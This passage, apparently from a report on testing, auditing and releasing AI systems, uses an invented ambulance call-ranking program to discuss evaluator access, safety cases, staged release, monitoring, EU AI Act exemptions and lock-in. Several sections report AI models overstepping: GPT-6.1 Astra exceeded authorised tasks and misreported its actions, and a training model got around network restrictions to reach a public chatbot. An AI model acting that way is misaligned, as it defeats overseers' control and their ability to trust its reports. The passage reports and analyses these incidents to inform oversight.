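- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, makes the same point. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

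The table compares the terms for each evaluator.

| Evaluator | Access | Payment | Publication and redaction | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | None | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
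| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's as announced, but apparently more limited so far | Anthropic pays | More limited rights than METR's | Direct, as announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Unclear | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
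| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one large training run | None | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Pre-approved models and safety documents | Unclear | Transluce publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Pre-approved researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Reports mainly to OpenAI, but will also publish findings | Works inside OpenAI |

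### The dispute over access and redaction

Critics mainly object that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something better in September, when he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident until the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

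OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

The criticism seems right about the promise, but limited access can still be useful. British and American government testers had less access than this and still found safety problems before release, which the developers dealt with. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed, and a good result for one run would be weak evidence about OpenAI's other models.

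OpenAI's rule about conversations with staff could matter more than Apollo's lack of Slack access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the logs Apollo could see didn't show this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. The rule therefore gives OpenAI the most control over facts that were never recorded, though it is reasonable for OpenAI to want to keep office rumours out of a published report.

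Critics object to redaction at Anthropic as well. In his September essay proposing embedded evaluators, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could redact sensitive security, legal and proprietary information, but not findings it merely disliked. Chiodo thinks a company that starts with such a condition has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political interests to determine what companies remove.

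Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a way for outsiders to reach conclusions from evidence the public can't see.

Some redaction is hard to avoid, because an audit report shouldn't explain how to defeat a safeguard. Commercial secrets are a harder case, because the same details can matter for judging risk. Anthropic doesn't let METR see its model architecture by default, partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. That exclusion alone keeps METR's work below AAL-3, which requires full access to every model. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly offers some protection, but readers would learn from a dispute only that something may be wrong. Someone independent of both sides would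 have to read the full text to settle the dispute, and neither company's published terms seem to provide for that.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

A reader who has only the published report can still ask:

- Which version did the auditor examine, and are people using that version now?
- Who wrote the criteria?
- What did the auditor check directly, and what did it accept because the company said so?
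- Who chose the records the auditor read and the employees it interviewed?
- What did the auditor ask for and not receive?
- How much time did it have, and how much did it think it needed?
- Who selected and paid the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell to the company or need from it?
- Who could change or block the report, and does the auditor explain what changed?
- If there had been a serious problem, how likely is it that this auditor would have found it?
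- Which changes to the system would make the conclusion out of date, and who is watching for them?

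## The decision to release and the stages after it

By now the ambulance service could have a test report, the results of several trials, a list of red-team findings and an audit. It still has to decide whether to let the program rank real calls. A safety case puts all this evidence into one argument that other people can check.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The argument starts from a claim about the whole system. The people writing the safety case split this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true and attach evidence to each. They also state their assumptions, which in UK government guidance on defence projects include staff numbers, training levels and the operating environment. Finally, they record what safety engineers call defeaters, which are doubts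 that would defeat the claim if they proved correct.

The ambulance service might claim that, within the stated operating conditions, no more than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls end up in the non-urgent queue. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks no more than 1 in 100 life-threatening calls too low | In a silent trial, it ranked 35 of 5,000 too low | Next year's callers resemble those in the trial | Hospital records reveal emergencies that the trial's clinicians also missed |
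| Handlers correct at least 9 in 10 of those errors | They corrected 27 of 29 planted errors | Handlers are as careful on a live shift as in the simulator | Handlers correct fewer errors late in a night shift |
| Every rank reaches the dispatcher within ten seconds | Logs from the silent trial | The service takes no more than 300 calls an hour | A heatwave brings 500 calls an hour |

Together, the first two sub-claims give the limit of 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of 1 in 100. The evidence supports the claim about the model, because with 35 errors in 5,000 calls, the upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate is about 0.93%, just below 1 in 100.

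The evidence doesn't support the claim about the handlers. They corrected 27 of 29 errors (93%), but handlers with a true rate of exactly 90% would do at least this well 43% of the time. The result is even compatible with a true rate of 80%. At that rate, if the model misranked 1 in 100 calls, the system would fail 20 patients a year, twice the limit.

In an honest safety case, the service would have to mark this sub-claim as unsupported. It could improve the handlers' screens and retest with 61 new planted errors, where two or fewer misses would meet the 95% standard. Or it could have a clinician check every non-urgent call, which would need a different safety case.

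### The Nimrod and one-sided argument

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) restates its criticisms. The manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session.

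The inquiry's report, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, says the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in other military safety cases, whose writers argued that the equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be, and tended to give customers the answer they wanted.

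One response is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, who says that a safety case needs skilled critics as well as people who can write it, and that the critics are too often missing. But appointing an outsider isn't enough. Haddon-Cave reports that the defence company QinetiQ had an independent role in the Nimrod case, and the case still missed the danger. The ambulance service should ask its reviewer to try to defeat the argument, for example by repeating the planted-error test at four in the morning.

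Another reply is to include the evidence against the claim. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". He agreed with Kelly and a colleague that they should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. Safety cases should also identify where controls are inadequate. The table's last column serves this purpose, provided somebody investigates each doubt. Starting early also helps. UK government guidance warns that a case begun after the design is final often becomes an "apologetic" attempt to make the best of choices it can no longer influence.

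Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but the evidence for them is thinner than that suggests. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, argued that pressure for this style of regulation often came from the companies being certified. Wilkinson replies that complying was neither cheap nor easy, and made companies take much more responsibility. This answers the suspicion that companies wanted an easy option, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevented accidents, and the Nimrod's safety case was expensive too. AI developers also can't simply rely on the record of older industries, because Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for the most capable AI models diverge from established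 methods.

### Who decides, and when

The person who decides whether to release the system should be accountable for patients' safety and free to refuse. In the ambulance service this could be the medical director, but not the manager who chose the program and has promised a launch date. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line staff to have a major role in writing the safety case, so call handlers should help write it. The independent reviewer should report to the medical director without going through the project team.

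Large AI developers usually give this work to internal bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, and several governance councils at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions on whether protections are sufficient, which leaves unclear which decisions the group must review.

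The release conditions, like the stopping rules for the trials, should be fixed before the decision-maker sees the results. Otherwise somebody will argue that 93% confidence is high enough, which is much harder to do if the medical director has already signed a condition requiring 95%.

Some AI developers publish conditions of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. People still have to judge which safeguards are sufficient.

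### A refusal: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them.

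Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Without a fixed minimum for staying within scope, a manager could have argued that this persistence made up for the failures. The persistence and the failures may be connected, since a model that keeps going when a task is hard may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

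This refusal shows that OpenAI's checks can stop a release, whereas none of the six red-teaming exercises studied by Feffer and colleagues stopped one. But the published accounts give neither scores nor pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI chose the pass marks before it saw the results. An ambulance service that refused a program should record the failed condition, the result and what would have to change before it reconsidered. It should also tell the developer, which may be selling the same program elsewhere.

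OpenAI has begun asking for safety evidence before a model is finished. Waiting until release would be too late for models that can break out of a test environment. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

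### Staged release

In a staged release, the service gives the program a growing share of calls and sets a condition for each increase. The table shows what the service could learn at each stage, assuming it chooses the calls at random and discovers every failure. The third column uses 95% confidence.

| Share of calls | Life-threatening calls a year | Failure rates excluded by a year without failure | Time needed to test a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
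|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Above about 3% | 30 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | Above about 0.3% | 3 years |
| 100% | 10,000 | Above about 0.03% | Less than 4 months |

The early stages are good at catching large faults. Suppose a problem with the live telephone connection makes the program miss one emergency in five. Running the program on 1% of traffic for two months would have about a 98% chance of revealing the problem, and the program would miss about three emergencies in that time. At full scale, it would miss more than 300 over the same period.

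Early stages are poor at catching rarer faults. A program that missed 1 in 500 emergencies, twice the limit, would have an 82% chance of missing none in a year at 1% of traffic, and a 14% chance at 10%. The test on 2,995 past calls would almost certainly have rejected this program before launch. A service that skipped the test and spent a year at each stage would probably see the program miss a real patient's emergency only after moving to 10% of traffic.

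The real figures would be worse, because the service would never learn of some failures. A patient might recover at home, or take a taxi to hospital, where nobody connects the case to the original call. If the service learned of only half its failures, a year at 10% with no known failures would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. Starting in a quiet district could also mislead the service, much as Waymo's early miles in San Francisco were easier than its later ones.

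Completing a stage without problems does not by itself justify moving to the next. Under the UK defence guidance, a safety report should recommend whether a project should progress and confirm that people can manage the risks of the next stage. When the program ranks 1% of calls, handlers still rank the other 99% themselves and stay in practice. At 100%, they may check the program's ranks less carefully, so the service should repeat the planted-error test as the program's share of calls grows.

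OpenAI moves its models from research to use by employees and then to outside customers, and requires a safety review before each move. Before restoring some access to the internal model that had misbehaved in ways its tests missed, the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system running, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Replaying these situations was a reasonable way to retest known failures, but it provides only weak evidence that the system would catch new ones.

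### When a change reopens testing

A safety case covers one version of a system, used in one way, so the service should agree with the developer in advance on which tests to repeat after each kind of change. If the developer retrains the model, the service needs to repeat the accuracy test and probably the planted-error test. Redesigning the screen doesn't affect the model's accuracy but could change how many errors handlers correct. Extending the program to a new region or language changes the operating conditions, even if the software stays the same.

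Some changes happen without a decision by the service or the developer. If the program depends on another company's language model, that company may update the model. The contract should require notice of updates, and the service can rerun a fixed set of past calls every week to detect an unannounced change. It should count how many ranks differ, because a new version with the same overall accuracy could fix 30 old errors and introduce 30 new ones.

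Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as the European Commission sets it out, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will keep using it. The Act defines this broadly as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Using the ambulance program to decide which callers get no ambulance would probably qualify.

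Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A developer could, for example, plan to retrain the ranking program every month on new calls and specify how far its behaviour may change.

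In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Planning updates in advance suits software that changes often, because a full assessment of every update would discourage useful repairs. But the plan needs specific limits. If it says only that retraining will "maintain or improve performance", the developer could comply by improving the average even if the program gets worse for callers who speak Portuguese. In the EU, the ambulance developer would also carry out any new assessment itself, under the same internal control as the first. The service should therefore keep its own rules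 for retesting, whether or not the law counts a change as substantial.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

After release, the service should match the program's ranks with hospital records and count the emergencies the program missed. It should also track faster signals, such as delayed ranks or a sudden rise in how many ranks handlers change, because hospital records may take weeks to arrive.

At full traffic, the service takes about 833 life-threatening calls a month, so a program exactly at the limit would miss slightly fewer than one a month. If the service withdraws the program after four misses in any month, a program at the limit would trigger this rule by bad luck about once in eight years. A program ten times worse would have about a 97% chance of triggering it in the first month. But a program only twice as bad as the limit would take about 11 months on average to trigger it, so the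 service also needs to watch the total over a longer period.

The amended AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, makes a monitoring plan part of the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for Annex III systems. Providers must also report serious incidents. The ambulance developer would report to the EU's AI Office if it had built its program on its own general-purpose model, but normally to a national authority if it had used another company's model. The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system the Office supervises, after notifying the national authority.

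A service shouldn't wait for an order. Before launch, it could agree to stop using the program if:

- it misses four or more emergencies in a month
- one miss reveals a fault that could affect many other calls, such as transcripts that lose their last sentence
- ranks arrive too late to use for more than 15 minutes
- the monitoring stops working
- the developer changes the program without notice

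Somebody also has to act on the alarm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told staff to pause the affected activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

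OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That helps if the delay was technical, but not if people spent the time deciding whether to give the order. The ambulance service should let the duty manager switch the program off at any hour without asking permission, and require the medical director's approval to switch it back on. While the program is off, handlers would rank calls themselves, which they can do safely only if they have kept in practice.

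## Why design choices become costly to reverse

The longer the ambulance service uses the ranking program, the more people and equipment depend on it, and the harder it becomes to undo some of the decisions the developer made before the first live call. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect which later choices are available or practical. It can lead to lock-in, where users stay with a choice because the switching cost, which includes everything they would have to buy, retrain, rebuild or give up, is greater than the benefit of switching.

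Suppose the developer gave the program three ranks because the old calls it was trained on had three. Two years later, hospital records show that suspected strokes need a rank of their own. Retraining the model would take a fortnight, but by now the dispatchers' screens have three columns, 300 handlers have memorized the three ranks, hospitals plan staffing around them, and the health ministry has set a response time for each.

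### The argument and its source

The argument for testing such choices harder has four premises:

1. Developers make basic design choices early, when they know little about how the system will behave in use.
2. Everyone who adopts the system adds something that depends on those choices.
3. The cost of changing a choice grows with the number of things that depend on it.
4. Evidence of harm often arrives after many people have adopted the system.

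If all four are true, a choice that others will build on deserves more scrutiny before release than one the developer can easily change later.

The tension between the first and third premises comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent harm from a technology, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology, but Collingridge argued that they rarely have both the knowledge and the power at the same time. By the time they see the need for change, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

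Apart from the expense, reversal is difficult because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasises. In the ambulance example, those with such an interest might include a private ambulance firm that earns more for top-ranked calls, or a manager who was promoted for introducing the program.

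The Epic sepsis model supports the fourth premise, because hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time the University of Michigan published its critical study. A rare fault may become noticeable only after many organizations have adopted a system. For example, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 life-threatening calls would harm about one patient a year at a single ambulance service, which is too few for anyone to see a pattern. Across twenty such services, the fault would harm about twenty patients a year, and someone might notice the pattern.

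The first premise is weaker, because developers sometimes know enough, or could find out. AECL, for example, knew of the hardware protections it left out of the Therac-25. This affects the conclusion, because more scrutiny before release helps only if it could reveal the problem. If nobody could have foreseen the need for a separate stroke rank, another year of testing with three ranks might not have revealed it either. In that case, making the ranks easy to change would have been more useful.

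In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion about environmental harm. They list path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental risks, and recommend that developers complete standardised risk assessments before releasing a model or deploying it on a large scale. They acknowledge that these risks are hard to quantify, which also makes the assessments difficult.

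### Arthur's model of adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur considers people who choose one after another between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He shows how a small early lead can decide which technology everyone uses.

Suppose two designs, A and B, compete. Half of all newcomers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a design's value, perhaps because more people can help with problems. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, a newcomer who prefers B compares

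8 + 0.1*a* with 10 + 0.1*b*

and picks A once *a* − *b* is greater than 20. The table shows the choices when nobody has adopted B yet.

| Adopters of A | Newcomer who prefers A | Newcomer who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A is worth 10, B is worth 8: picks A | A is worth 8, B is worth 10: picks B |
| 10 | A is worth 11, B is worth 8: picks A | A is worth 9, B is worth 10: picks B |
| 30 | A is worth 13, B is worth 8: picks A | A is worth 11, B is worth 10: picks A |
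| 1,000 | A is worth 110, B is worth 8: picks A | A is worth 108, B is worth 10: picks A |

Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone picks A, so its lead can only grow. When A leads by 1,000, B's own value would have to rise from 10 to more than 108 to attract even a newcomer who prefers B.

Which design gets ahead depends on chance. If newcomers who prefer A and newcomers who prefer B arrive in random order, one design gains a decisive lead after 441 newcomers on average, and each design is equally likely to win. Even if 52% of newcomers preferred B, A would still win about 16% of the time.

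Arthur writes in his abstract that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily undo lock-in. Suppose a government offers a subsidy worth 5 to anyone who picks B. While A's lead is below 30, every newcomer picks B. Between 30 and 70, only those who already prefer B pick it, and above 70 nobody does. Expectations can make lock-in worse, because newcomers who believe A will win may pick it before its lead justifies the choice.

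*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, points out that the overall outcome can be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally. To extend the example slightly, suppose 1,000 people use A, nobody uses B, and B improves by 5. If everyone moved to B together, those who first preferred A would gain 3 and those who preferred B would gain 7. But a person who moved alone would lose about 100 in benefits from A's other users, so nobody moves.

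This result depends on how much adopters add to each other's benefit. If that added benefit stopped growing after a design's first 15 adopters, it could never exceed 1.5. Each newcomer's own valuations of the two designs differ by 2, so newcomers would keep choosing the design they preferred and both designs would survive.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the 1983 paper over six years, partly because increasing returns seemed rare, but the theory has since become standard for technology markets. An ambulance program has some of these returns, because handlers who change jobs already know how to use a common program and neighbouring services can pass calls to each other without translating the ranks. These benefits probably level off after a few dozen services, so Arthur's model explains why a region settles on one program better than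 it explains how hard that program is to replace. Within a single service, lock-in comes mostly from what its own staff and suppliers have built around the program.

### What comes to depend on an AI system

Other software can depend on details of a model's behaviour that its developer never promised to keep. Suppose a hospital prepares its trauma team whenever the ranking program reports more than 80% confidence that a call is life-threatening. The developer then releases a more accurate model that reports only 70% for many of the same calls. The hospital stops preparing for those patients, although nobody has changed its software. The developer may not even know that the hospital uses the confidence figure.

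*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which one hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate when it advises on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The fourth allocates beds, using the third system's output as one input.

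The company behind the risk estimate then retrains its model on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the anaesthesia and alarm systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their developers validated them, and the alarm system could get worse as a result. The hospital would have to test all four systems together after an update to one of them, or refuse the update. Schnurr invented the case, so it shows how the problem could arise but is not evidence of how often it does.

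People adapt to a model too, including to its mistakes. Suppose the ranking program misranks 100 of the 10,000 life-threatening calls a year, nearly all of them about elderly people who have fallen. Handlers have learned to check those calls and correct 90 of the 100 errors, so 10 patients end up in the wrong queue. A new version makes only 50 errors, but they are scattered among calls whose ranking handlers have learned to trust. Handlers correct half of them, so the number of patients in the wrong queue rises from 10 to 25. Handlers would probably adjust in time, but until they did, more patients would end up in the wrong queue than before.

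Handlers may also lose the skill of ranking calls without the program. If a fifth of them leave each year and their replacements train only with the program, then after three years nearly half the staff will never have ranked calls without it, and after five years about two-thirds. The service would then have to train people before it could return to its old procedure.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that standards decline for everyone if most users stop checking an AI system's output, and that this can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. Checking takes effort, so each user may do better by relying on the output. Hila thinks institutions can prevent the decline by setting norms that commit individuals to checking. The argument is based on a theoretical model, without data on real users, though it is consistent with the experiments on automation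 bias.

Hardware is harder to change than software. A car maker can send new driving software to 100,000 cars overnight, but if that software needs a sensor the cars lack, somebody has to install one in each car. At $1,000 per sensor, that would cost $100 million before any testing of the result.

Contracts add a cost that the parties can foresee. A service three years into a five-year contract may have to pay for the remaining two even if it stops using the program. The developer may also own the records of how the program ranked past calls, which a rival developer would need for comparison.

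Safety evidence also makes a program harder to replace. After two years, the service's tests, trials and live results all relate to the present program. A replacement might be better, but it would have no such evidence behind it. The service would have to pay for new tests, and a cautious medical director could reasonably prefer a program with known faults to one with unknown faults. More demanding safety checks can therefore make a bad early choice last longer, which is another reason to get the choice right before release.

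### Article 111(2): the law and older systems

The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to keep an old design unchanged. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the Act's high-risk duties start is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly after that date. For the ranking program, those duties start on 2 December 2027. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to old systems.

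The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt its whole type and model. A developer that sold its ranking program to one small service in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A publicly run ambulance service would probably count as a public authority, but it could still use the program for 32 months after the high-risk duties start, and would handle nearly 27,000 life-threatening calls in that time. A private ambulance company might never have to replace it.

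The European Commission's *Recital 177* gives reasons for exempting old systems from new requirements, including legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continuity of use. Continuity of use closely fits the path-dependence argument, since legislators hesitate to impose new requirements on a system that people already rely on.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The AI Act*, is not convinced by the aim of avoiding disruption. It notes that product safety law usually sets a date after which companies must stop selling products that don't comply, and that the AI Act does something similar for general-purpose models. Developers who released such models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Hogan Lovells was writing before the 2026 amendment, which left this difference in place.

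Critics of the amendment expected it to reward companies for launching early. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the exemption "a loophole" and says the incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems because they have the most obligations to avoid. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gives the example of a hiring system that could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Both were speaking in April 2026, before the amendment became law. They seem right about the incentive, but they were making a prediction, and the article offers no evidence that companies had begun to rush.

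A company that launches early also has a reason not to improve its system. Legal 500 notes that a significant later design change would bring the system under the Act. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, advises companies to document the design before the cut-off date and control changes carefully afterwards. This is sensible legal advice, but it could be bad for safety. Suppose the ranking program misranks overdose calls and correcting this would cost €5,000. If the correction also triggered €200,000 in compliance costs, the developer might leave the fault alone.

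How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn depends on an original conformity assessment. A system that predates the duties has never had one, so it is unclear how its developer could use the exception. Schnurr identifies a similar difficulty for general-purpose systems, which also lack an assessed baseline.

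Rapid changes in technology may limit the problem. If the developer built the program on another company's language model, that company will probably withdraw the model within a few years, and replacing it could well count as a significant change. Hogan Lovells considers a similar possibility but thinks most high-risk systems serve a specific purpose and won't need significant design changes. A small model that sorts calls on the service's own computers could run unchanged for a decade.

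### QWERTY and the value of switching

A design can last a long time without being a bad one. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur did his early work, illustrates lock-in with the QWERTY keyboard, which it says is not the most efficient layout, and with VHS video cassettes, which beat the technically better Beta format. Economists dispute the keyboard example. QWERTY's widespread use does not show that another layout would be worth learning.

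Whether it is worth switching from QWERTY to a new keyboard layout depends on how much faster the new layout is and how long it takes to learn. Suppose a typist types for 800 hours a year and would need 100 hours to learn the new layout. If it were 10% faster, the typist would recover those hours in about 15 months. If it were 2% faster, recovering them would take more than six years, and staying with QWERTY would be reasonable for someone who happened to learn it first.

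Economists distinguish degrees of path dependence according to whether anyone lost by the early choice and could have avoided the loss. Applied to the three ranks, the possibilities are:

- Four ranks would be no better than three. History explains why the service has three, but patients lose nothing.
- Four ranks would be better, but nobody could have known that when the developer chose. The loss is real, but it was not a mistake, and harder testing before release would not have prevented it.
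- Four ranks would be better, and the developer or the service could have found this out at an affordable cost before everyone adopted three.

The argument for more scrutiny before release depends mainly on the last possibility. The first Epic sepsis model seems to be an example, because hospitals could have tested it on their own patients before relying on it. It is harder to say how common such cases are, because people remember designs that lasted and caused trouble, and have little reason to count early choices that turned out well or were quietly replaced.

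### Are late changes really more expensive?

Some faults are simple to fix even when they are found late. In Microsoft's video application, for example, the fix was to update and isolate one component. So the common claim in software engineering that a fault costs more to fix the later it is found doesn't hold for every fault. If it did, developers would have reason to test every choice exhaustively before release. The cost of a late change depends a great deal on whether other people have to change something too, as these invented figures for the ranking program illustrate.

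| Change | Work for the developer | Work for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt street name | An hour | None |
| Retrain the model on recent calls | Two weeks | Repeat the accuracy test and probably the planted-error test |
| Add a fourth rank | Two weeks | New screens, training for 300 handlers, new response times, changes to hospital software |
| Rank calls from video as well as sound | Six months | New equipment in every control room, new privacy rules, a full set of trials |

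Retraining the model and adding a rank each take the developer two weeks, so the developer's time is a poor measure of how hard either choice is to reverse.

A change may be just as worthwhile when a system has more users, even if the total work increases, because the benefits can grow too. If adding a stroke rank took one ambulance service 3,000 hours of work and saved two lives a year, the same change at twenty services would take 60,000 hours and save forty lives a year. The third premise is therefore not enough to show lock-in. Something else must prevent the change, such as services having to switch on the same day because they share hospitals, or a developer having to pay for the work while patients receive the benefit. If the twenty services took three years to agree, the delay would lose 120 lives that the new rank could have saved.

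A company can correct many faults in a ranking program overnight, which it could not do with a bridge or an aircraft engine. This is the strongest objection to the whole argument. A developer that runs the program on its own computers can change a threshold for every customer at once, and change it back the next morning if something goes wrong. But the update does not change the handlers' habits, the hospitals' software or the ministry's targets. Fast updates make the model itself easier to replace, and can also make it riskier to depend on. In Schnurr's hospital, a routine update caused the trouble by changing what the other systems received.

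Lock-in also need not be permanent. Hila expects users to abandon a settled habit once errors lower their trust enough. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to shape the spread of AI, but criticises forecasts in which society follows a technology without resistance. People can organise against a technology, and governments can redirect it. In Arthur's example, users stay with A because each would have to switch on their own. A health ministry could remove that obstacle by requiring all twenty ambulance services to adopt the stroke rank on the same day, though it would still have to pay for the training.

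## What reversals have cost in practice

The stroke rank is an invented example, but people have tried to reverse real design choices, with very different results. Most US laboratories replaced a formula for kidney function within about two years, but Tesla has not yet offered an official upgrade for a car computer that it introduced in 2019 and now admits is inadequate. The other cases here concern what language models learn, how AI agents read outside text, and the US military's dependence on a single model.

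### Race in kidney-function estimates

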